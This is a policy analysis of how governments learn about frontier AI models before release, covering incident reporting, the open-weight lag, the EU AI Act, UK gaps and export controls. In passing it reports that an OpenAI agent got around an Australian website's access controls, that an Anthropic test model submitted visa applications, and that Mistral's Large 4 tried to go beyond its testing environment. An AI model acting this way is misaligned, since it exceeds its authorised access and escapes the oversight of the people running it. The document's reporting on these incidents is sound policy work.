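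The state laws would probably not have required a report. Nobody was killed or injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got around an Australian website's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. If a report had been required, it would have gone to California, which had no duty to inform Australia. The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the incident better, but those reports go to Brussels.

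OpenAI's own policy has no fixed deadline for such cases. On 16 September, it published a framework for reporting model misalignment, along with six reports that apparently didn't include the Australian incident. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track", and OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of them "as soon as possible". There can be good reasons to delay publication, since attackers could use the details before the victim has fixed the weakness, but these don't apply to telling the victim privately.

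The case also shows how an incident report could give notice of a release. Suppose OpenAI had planned to release the internal model on 3 September, the day it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. There is no evidence here that the two were the same model. Australia would have learned that the model existed 18 days before its release under a 24-hour reporting rule, and 4 days before under a 15-day rule. The email OpenAI actually sent would have arrived a week after the release. If OpenAI had detected the access on the day it happened and reported it within 72 hours, Australia would have had 74 days' notice. But an email like the one OpenAI sent would have told officials mainly about a security hole in their server, and they would have had to ask about the model's abilities and release date.

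### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

In mid-October, the leaders of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

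The warning, as Stan quotes it, gives no deadline in hours or days and cites no statute. According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. The demand therefore seems to rest on political pressure. Companies that depend on the administration's goodwill may well respond to that pressure, but neither they nor the public can tell when a notification becomes "delayed".

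Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. If the system covers incidents in which test models cause no injury, federal officials could learn of unreleased models from incidents that the states' definitions leave out.

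A federal system could also replace some state reporting. California, New York and Illinois each allow developers to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state designates it as at least substantially equivalent to its own incident rules. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports when the federal government does. California's law doesn't require copies, so its officials could learn of fewer incidents than they do now. A federal reporting requirement without a deadline could hardly qualify as equivalent to one with a 15-day deadline, let alone a 72-hour one.

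## Frontier-level models released without notice to governments

Every route described so far depends on a developer that is willing or obliged to tell a government about its model. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi publish some of the strongest open-weight models and have no publicly known arrangement of this kind with the American or British government. Officials in both countries therefore usually learn of these models when everyone else does. Instead of notice, they have some lead time, because open-weight models tend to reach a given ability some months after the leading closed models, whose weights stay with the developer.

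### Who is outside which arrangement

| Arrangement | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements (May 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Meta, Mistral, all Chinese developers |
| AISI testing | Developers that cooperate | Chinese developers, as far as is publicly known |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer a covered model | Developers that stay away, and perhaps all open-weight models |
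| California, New York and Illinois laws | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Smaller training runs, however capable the model |
| EU AI Act | Providers anywhere that supply a systemic-risk model in the EU | Models below 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission designates them |
| China's filing rules | Services for the public in mainland China | Services offered only abroad |

A developer's nationality is only one reason a frontier-level model can be released without notice to governments. Another is that the developer trained it efficiently. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the training compute of many models and scores them on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

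| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4×10^24 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points above the original GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute. Given the uncertainty in the scores, it is about level with GPT-5, which used roughly eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. GPT-4 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but Kimi K2.5 would not. American open-weight models can also fall below the threshold, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.9×10^24 FLOP. These compute figures are outside estimates and may omit some of the compute that the Commission counts, such as compute used to generate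 synthetic data.

The threshold is also starting to cover models that are no longer exceptional. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Commission is legally required to update the threshold when necessary. But raising it to exclude weaker models would leave efficient models like Kimi K2.5 even further below it. Designating individual models based on their capabilities would address both problems, though the Commission would first have to know about those models.

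### What Beijing learns

The Chinese government may have notice of a Chinese model's release when no other government does. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* lists the main Chinese regulations, including the Interim Measures for generative AI services, and notes that most of their rules bind providers rather than users.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under separate rules on recommendation algorithms, the algorithm filing is due within ten working days after the service starts, so it gives no advance notice. But in practice the regulator also expects providers to register a large language model before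 they open it to the public. The provider applies to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. The application includes the security assessment, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The Chinese government can therefore get information about a Chinese chatbot before its launch, but mainly about its content. A list of blocked keywords doesn't help anyone judge whether a model can hack a power company. The Interim Measures also exclude companies that don't offer their service to the public in mainland China. A developer that only uploads its model weights to a foreign platform might have nothing to register, although few large Chinese developers would want to risk relying on that exclusion.

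The Chinese government has considered going further by limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, including models not yet released. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, which relays a Reuters report, describes talks about these limits in mid-2026 between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In May, an expert panel had proposed three tiers: registration for basic open-source tools, a security review for advanced technology, and domestic use only, or no public release, for the most sensitive models. Officials running such a review would have to see a model before its release. Other governments would still get no notice, but attackers abroad would have fewer Chinese models to download. Nothing had been settled when The Decoder reported on the talks, and Z.ai later published the weights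 of a model with strong hacking capabilities in August.

### Chinese developers under the EU AI Act

On paper, the EU has a right to notice that the United States and Britain lack. The amended AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A free public download counts as supply. An open licence can exempt a provider from some paperwork, but Arab48 notes that the exemption excludes systemic-risk models. If Moonshot trained a model with 2×10^25 FLOP and let Europeans download it, it would have to notify the Commission just as OpenAI would.

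No Chinese provider is publicly known to have notified the European Commission of a model. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice and that the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since August 2025, but it does not name any providers. The AI Act requires a list of systemic-risk models, which would help show whether any Chinese provider has given notice, but the Commission does not seem to have published one.

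The absence of a notification isn't evidence of a breach. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 were all below the threshold, so their developers didn't have to give notice of them. There is less information about newer models, such as GLM-5, for which Epoch AI gives no compute estimate.

The European Commission can also learn about models that developers have not notified. Its AI Office sent formal questions to Chinese companies in August 2026. The office was also closely monitoring DeepSeek, according to an internal document cited in MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. The Commission may designate an unnotified model as a systemic risk and order its withdrawal from the European market, but copies already downloaded would stay in use. An order would therefore mostly affect European businesses that obey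 the law and would barely affect an attacker with a copy. Earlier European action against DeepSeek had a similarly limited reach. *DeepSeek One Year Later* found that regulatory friction kept the company's market share low in the West, while worldwide downloads rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after the release of its R1 model.

### The adaptation buffer

A government that gets no notice of an open-weight model can still learn from the closed models that precede it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, officials know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen defences against it.

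Toner argues that the best model at any moment costs more to train than its predecessors, but the cost of reproducing a *given* level of performance falls quickly. A government that wants to follow the frontier can watch the few companies with large computing clusters. If it wants to stop anyone from getting a model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the necessary hardware gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

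She concludes that governments should delay the spread of dangerous abilities somewhat and use that time well, rather than try to prevent the spread forever. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for reducing the harm AI causes at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end by holding back open equivalents of the strongest models for a while. Better forecasts and tests can make it start earlier, because officials can begin preparing once they know that a specific ability is coming. Early access also makes the buffer start earlier, but only for a government that has such access.

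She doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or operators of critical infrastructure might be very slow to change. The argument also addresses only misuse by people. A months-long lead over attackers would be little help against models that escape human control.

### How long the lag is

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It repeated the comparison on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This test is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher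 central estimate.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the gap between open and closed models may be larger than it appears. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

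The main British source on hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, and ten runs at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the separate tasks, and got about as far in the simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured open-weight models as six to ten months behind closed ones.

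AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the real lag could be slightly shorter. Other estimates of the lag differ.

| Source | What the open models matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
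| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, best open model | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability | 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The CAISI figures come from release dates in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026), where the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations measured the cyber lag differently, so the table is not evidence that it shrank until July and then grew.

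The lag can disappear depending on the benchmark. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities. Epoch AI still placed the model half a year behind on its broader cyber index.

An average can also mislead about a particular ability. AISI warns that open models may not match on the same schedule the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. When AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July on a benchmark of 41 real browser flaws, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may partly explain the lag. If so, restricting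 a closed model to trusted partners could lengthen the lag, because competitors without access would struggle to train on its outputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability goes on public release on day 0, and an open-weight model with the same ability follows 120 days later. Officials who got early access 30 days before the closed release have

30 + 120 = 150 days

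before anyone can download an equivalent. If they spend the base case's 23 days on access, testing and a decision, 127 days remain. The other rows change one assumption each.

| Case | Officials get access | Weights public | Days between | Left after 23 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Day −30 | Day 120 | 150 | 127 |
| No early access | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 | 97 |
| Lag of 210 days | Day −30 | Day 210 | 240 | 217 |
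| Lag of 60 days | Day −30 | Day 60 | 90 | 67 |
| Thief publishes the weights after release | Day −30 | Day 10 | 40 | 17 |
| Thief publishes the weights before release | Day −30 | Day −10 | 20 | −3 |
| Outside developer gets there first | Day −30 | Day −40 | −10 | −33 |

Early access provides only 30 of the 150 days. Halving the lag would take 60 days from officials, twice as many as losing early access. For defences against open-weight misuse, the length of the lag therefore matters more than whether early access lasts 14 days or 30. But an attacker who gets past the closed model's safeguards can misuse it from day 0, so officials have only the first 30 days to prepare for that attacker.

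Theft can be worse than the table suggests, because a thief who keeps the weights instead of publishing them can start using the ability while officials believe they still have four months. In the last row, officials have no closed model to learn from and first see the ability in a model that anyone can download. Toner raises the related possibility that someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any release.

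### What governments do without notice

Governments that get no notice mostly test the model after its release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July. Hospitals and banks that waited for the official assessment got it a month after attackers could download the model.

Testers can be faster when the developer releases the model in stages. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before the weights were due. The speed made the test narrower. The institutes ran only a selection of their evaluations, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark. They still gave Kimi K3 ten attempts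 at attacking the simulated company network, and it succeeded once. If its true success rate is one in ten, testers with time for only three attempts would probably have seen no successes.

The EU has begun similar work. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure machines, without having negotiated special access with the developers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing several Chinese models. With open weights, these testers need no agreement with the developer and no permission from Washington.

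Intelligence agencies may sometimes know more in advance, from intercepted communications, purchases of computing equipment or people inside a company, but there is little public evidence of how often they do. A secret warning would also be hard to use, because an agency that told thousands of hospitals to prepare for a particular Chinese model could expose its source.

Developers sometimes warn the public themselves. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, while selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the weights followed after the two weeks of testing. The public announcement thus gave foreign officials about 14 days' notice. That is too short at the base-case pace, even if Z.ai had given them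 access, and neither account names a government among the partners. Z.ai chose the delay and its length, and no American or British rule would stop it from publishing its next model on the day it announces it.

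## Notice for open-weight releases and for API deployments

While Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it could still change the model, strengthen its safeguards or cancel the release. Once the weights were released two weeks later, it could not change or recall the copies people had downloaded. A developer that offers its model only through an API can still change the model, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it after launch. Governments therefore have more reason to want notice of an open-weight release than of an API deployment, though how much more depends on the model.

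### The irreversibility argument

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, limit or close their accounts, add safeguards and withdraw the model. If someone discovers a dangerous ability ten days after launch that testers missed, the developer can't undo the harm already done, but it can prevent much of the harm that would have followed.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control access to it. People can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do, and share copies. They can also modify the weights to remove the safeguards. If the developer publishes a safer version, nobody has to switch to it. Pierre Stock, vice president of science at the French developer Mistral, concedes in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that "it's impossible to contain access"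 to a model once it is out.

Any measure that depends on the developer of an open-weight model has to come before the weights are published, so officials who want to ask for one have to know about the model by then. Measures that depend on other people, such as patching software or warning hospitals, can continue after either an open-weight release or an API deployment.

Testing after launch is still useful for an API model. The EU agency ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. If its testers had found a weakness in the safeguards in late September, OpenAI could have fixed it for every user at once. The same finding about a downloadable model would have helped defenders but would not have stopped anyone from using it.

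### Safeguards that survive changes to the weights

The argument would be weaker if developers could build in safeguards that users cannot remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to do this by filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the data they used to train 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training. Safeguards added after pre-training withstood less than a tenth as much. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues warn that tests of such safeguards can easily make them look more durable than they are.

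Filtering would probably work less well against hacking. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* attributes the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software, which also lets it find flaws. A developer could hardly filter out that ability and still sell a good programming model.

Developers also have to filter data before pre-training, so a government that learns of a model three weeks before its release is months too late to request filtering.

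### An expected-loss comparison

A small calculation shows how much the ability to withdraw a model could be worth. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that causes harm at a rate of h per day until defences catch up after N days. The developer discovers the problem and reacts after d days, and its reaction prevents a share w of the harm that would otherwise follow. The total loss is then

Loss = h × [d + (1 − w)(N − d)].

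For published weights, w is close to zero, so the loss is about h × N no matter how quickly the developer discovers the problem. The illustrative figures below use an h of one unit of harm per day and an N of 200 days.

| Case | d | w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, base case | 10 | 0.9 | 29 |
| API, slow discovery | 60 | 0.9 | 74 |
| API, weak response | 10 | 0.5 | 105 |
| Published weights | 10 | 0 | 200 |
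| Published weights, discovery after one day | 1 | 0 | 200 |

Finding the problem before release prevents the whole loss, provided the developer fixes it. The prevented loss is 29 units for the API model and 200 for the open-weight model, about seven times as much.

Whether it justifies a delay also depends on how likely the problem is and what people lose by waiting. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a problem, and two weeks of extra testing would find it half the time. The testing prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 29 = 1.45 units for the API model and 10 units for the published weights, or about 0.10 and 0.71 units per day over the 14 days. If the public loses 0.3 units per day of waiting, the delay is justified for the published weights but not for the API model.

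### Objections

An attacker may need only an afternoon of API access, and withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't recover a stolen database or take back instructions that someone has already received. Data in ENISA's November 2026 threat report suggest that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack is approaching zero. If 80 per cent of the harm in the example came in the first ten days, the loss from the API model would be 160 + 0.1 × 40 = 164 units, not much less than 200.

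This objection holds for harms that happen quickly, and it is a reason to want notice of API launches too, but not a reason to shorten notice of open-weight releases. An API developer also has records of what its customers did, which can help it find attackers and warn victims, but when an attacker uses a downloaded model, any records are on the attacker's own machine.

A second difficulty is that a new open-weight model may add little to what attackers can already download. Mistral's Large 4, previewed in October 2026, is an example. According to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Tom's Hardware), the preview scored 38 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, while at least five Chinese open-weight models scored between 39 and 46. On the firm's cyber index, Large 4 scored 50, level with GLM-5.3-Flash and below Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro,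 which scored 56.

For such a model, h should include only the additional harm. If existing open models already allow 95 per cent of the harm in the example, publishing one more adds 0.05 × 200 = 10 units. That is less than the 29 units from an API model with a new ability, so an average open-weight model may need less notice than a closed frontier model.

However, officials have to test a model to know how much it adds, and an overall score can hide a particular strength. On CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch real bugs in open-source programs, the Large 4 preview scored 82 per cent, more than MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 79. GPT-6 Astra scored zero and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 per cent, because they declined the tasks. Testers should therefore examine an open-weight model without its safeguards before concluding that it adds nothing.

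Defenders also gain from open weights. In its announcement, reported in Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*, Mistral argues that a provider's refusals can block legitimate vulnerability research and that losing access to a model during an incident can be a security risk. Customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access to it in the summer of 2026. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* also quotes Mistral as saying that attackers increasingly get around the safeguards of closed models, while defenders who follow the rules still face refusals. The European Commission has urged organisations to use available AI, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws faster, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. Government testers benefit too, since no foreign government can end their access to weights they have downloaded.

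These are good reasons to publish weights, but they don't show that a developer has to publish them without notice. The calculation should count the benefit to defenders as part of the daily loss from waiting, and that benefit would have to be large to outweigh two weeks of testing a model with a new and dangerous ability. A developer can also reduce that loss by giving some defenders the model first. Mistral gives selected partners a version of Large 4 with broader security abilities than the public version, which people can download without being vetted. Arab48 reports that Mistral vets the partners and that their contracts restrict tests to systems they own or have explicit permission to examine.

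### Mistral Large 4, October 2026

A developer may also argue that an earlier API launch gives enough notice. Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reported the same week that the weights would follow on 27 October, which would have given the public 21 days' warning.

The weights appeared on the platform Hugging Face on 29 October, two days later than that. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the announcement had promised them only by the end of the month, so Mistral kept its written promise. The actual interval was 23 days. That is exactly what officials need in the base case for access, testing and a decision, which leaves them no usable days. Officials with access from the first day would have had

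U = 23 − (0 + 14 + 4) = 5 days.

Some authorities apparently used the interval to test the model. Mistral said it was testing it with cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities until the weights came out, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. These testers had the same model with less moderation and extended cyber abilities, so they could see more of what it might do without its safeguards than ordinary API customers. Mistral did not name the authorities, and it is unclear which day they got access.

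ENISA may have been one of them. On 15 October, ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reported that the agency was testing how well Mistral's models could find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities. The article did not name Large 4. ENISA does not seem to have published any results, and there is no public sign that an authority asked Mistral to change the model or delay releasing the weights.

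The best-documented effect of the testing is on the product. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that governments and companies that tried the preview asked to be able to adjust its reasoning time. Mistral added two shorter reasoning modes. It also acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier, and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it has measured among open models, but this figure applies only while the safeguards remain in place.

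Mistral also kept training the model throughout the interval. Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming tasks on its own, rose from 28 per cent at the preview to 41 per cent at release. Its score on CyberGym-E2E, which tests bug finding, hardly changed, going from 82 per cent to 79. A two-week test that began on 6 October would have ended nine days before the release of a model that was noticeably better at programming. The bug-finding results might still have applied to the released model, but testers could not have known that without testing the final version.

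The preview gave officials fairly useful notice because they had a working model and an approximate release date. A developer could give them better notice by freezing the model before the preview. Mistral could also have published its API and weights on the same day, which would have given officials no notice.

Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports that Stock told Reuters Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it. People who download the weights have to contain the model themselves.

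### How current rules treat the difference

According to Mondaq, the EU AI Act lists release and distribution strategies, and the possibility of removing safeguards, among the factors that may influence systemic risk. But the deadlines for the notification and the Model Report are the same whether a model is offered through an API or released for download.

Under Articles 53 and 54 of the Act, a provider that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers have all the usual duties however they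 release them.

Open-weight models below the compute threshold can be released without advance notice to officials, whether or not they are exempt, because the AI Office gets the technical documentation only on request.

Mistral's licence probably wouldn't qualify in any case. Companies need a separate agreement to offer Large 4 itself as a service to others, and a free and open-source licence would not contain that commercial restriction.

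The company's documents don't state whether Large 4 poses systemic risk, as news.at points out. Mistral lists its predecessor, Large 3, simply as a "General Purpose AI Model". A rough estimate suggests that Large 4 is above the threshold. Clubic reports that training took two months, and Mistral gives the number of chips as 3,800. To reach 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, each chip would have to average

10^25 ÷ (3,800 × 60 × 86,400) ≈ 5.1×10^14 FLOP per second.

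That is about a fifth of the rated peak of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs often achieve a third or more. Idle chips or a shorter main run could still put the total below 10^25.

If Large 4 does pose systemic risk, its Model Report was due on 6 October, when Europeans could first use the API. In that case, the weights were a later version of the same model, and Mistral would have had to update the report if the extra training or the change in access undermined its case for accepting the risks. It would have had to finish the update before publishing the weights, but could have waited five business days, until 5 November, to give the AI Office access to it. Officials who read such an update a week late can still ask the developer of an API model to reverse the change, but by 5 November people could have been downloading Large 4's weights for a week.

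## What officials can order or request once notified

A developer can change or withdraw an API model within hours, but officials can't always make it do so. American officials have one power they can use quickly, which Congress created to control exports. The European Commission has broader powers that take longer to use, and British ministers can only ask developers to make changes or withdraw a model.

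From weakest to strongest, officials can ask for more information, ask for safeguards, ask for a staged release, impose export controls, or restrict or withdraw the model. The times in the table are estimates based on the cases and assumptions below.

| Response | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information | Request: days. Defense Production Act: weeks or months | AI Act, Article 91: about 7 weeks | Request: days |
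| Safeguards | Request: 1 to 18 days | Article 93, after an evaluation: 5 to 12 weeks | Request: days or weeks |
| Staged release | Request: about a day | Request: days. Article 93 restriction: about 18 days | Request: days |
| Export controls | Letter to the developer: about a day | National licensing, for exports from the EU | National licensing, for exports from Britain |
| Restriction or withdrawal | No general power, but an export-control letter can have this effect | Article 93: about 18 days, less if urgent | No power |

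### American requests and the export-control letter

American officials mostly respond with requests. They can ask for test results, access or a staged release under CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409. A president could compel reports through the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, but would first need to issue a new order. If officials ask for safeguards, the time needed to add them depends on the engineering. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, while Anthropic and the government took 18 days to resolve their dispute over Fable 5.

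A developer can't decline an export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it needs a licence to export a particular product. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments. The letter to Anthropic cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging and foundational technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

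Such a letter can affect people inside the United States because, under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national controlled technology counts as exporting it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that, if access to a model counts as an export, an export can take place even when the model and the user are both in the country.

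The rule doesn't restrict American citizens. Anthropic shut its models down for everyone only because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that developers consider whether they need such checks. A developer with these checks could comply with the same letter and keep serving Americans, so officials can't rely on this power to prevent misuse at home. The power would also be of little use after an open-weight release, because American export rules generally exempt published software and technology.

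### Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Its demand must state the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the board of national representatives, and it can require access to the model through an API or to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

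Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request, refusing access or giving misleading answers. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response.

The Commission can request risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawing a model. The Commission would have to consider withdrawal necessary and appropriate, and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip that period in an emergency. Withdrawal would take 18 days, with two weeks for the response and the base case's 4 days for a decision. Article 93 therefore allows the Commission to remove a model sooner than it could require a better safeguard, but the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal in court without an evaluation.

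For a safeguard, suppose the information stage takes 48 days, which is how long the Commission had already spent on its first formal requests by 11 October. Add 5 days for access, 14 for testing, 14 for the provider's response and 4 for the decision:

48 + 5 + 14 + 14 + 4 = 85 days.

If the Commission starts with the evaluation, the total is 37 days. The Model Report isn't due until launch, so in both cases the public would have had the model for more than a month. A negotiated solution could be quicker. The Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. Before launch, the Commission has all of these powers only if the Act applies to a model in testing, which is unsettled.

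### What is missing in the United Kingdom

No British statute lets a minister demand information about an upcoming model, require access to it, order safeguards, delay its launch or withdraw it. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the takeover of an AI company, but not a launch. Export controls apply to companies that export from Britain, and the strongest models come from elsewhere. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations, but only if an emergency is under way or about to happen, and worrying test results for an unreleased model would hardly qualify. These regulations lapse after 30 days, or within about a week if Parliament doesn't approve them, and the government didn't use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

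Britain also has no power to keep an American model available. The MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, businesses and researchers in Britain had lost a model they were already using (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

### Fable 5, 9 June to 1 July 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected partners doing defensive security work.

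American officials knew about the launch of Fable 5 in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government the date several times and that the government hadn't objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Neither publication gives the date of the first notice, so L can't be calculated.

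Some officials were worried before Fable launched. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA had already been pushing for emergency export controls. Anthropic had also damaged officials' trust. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told the government it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The government still let the launch go ahead.

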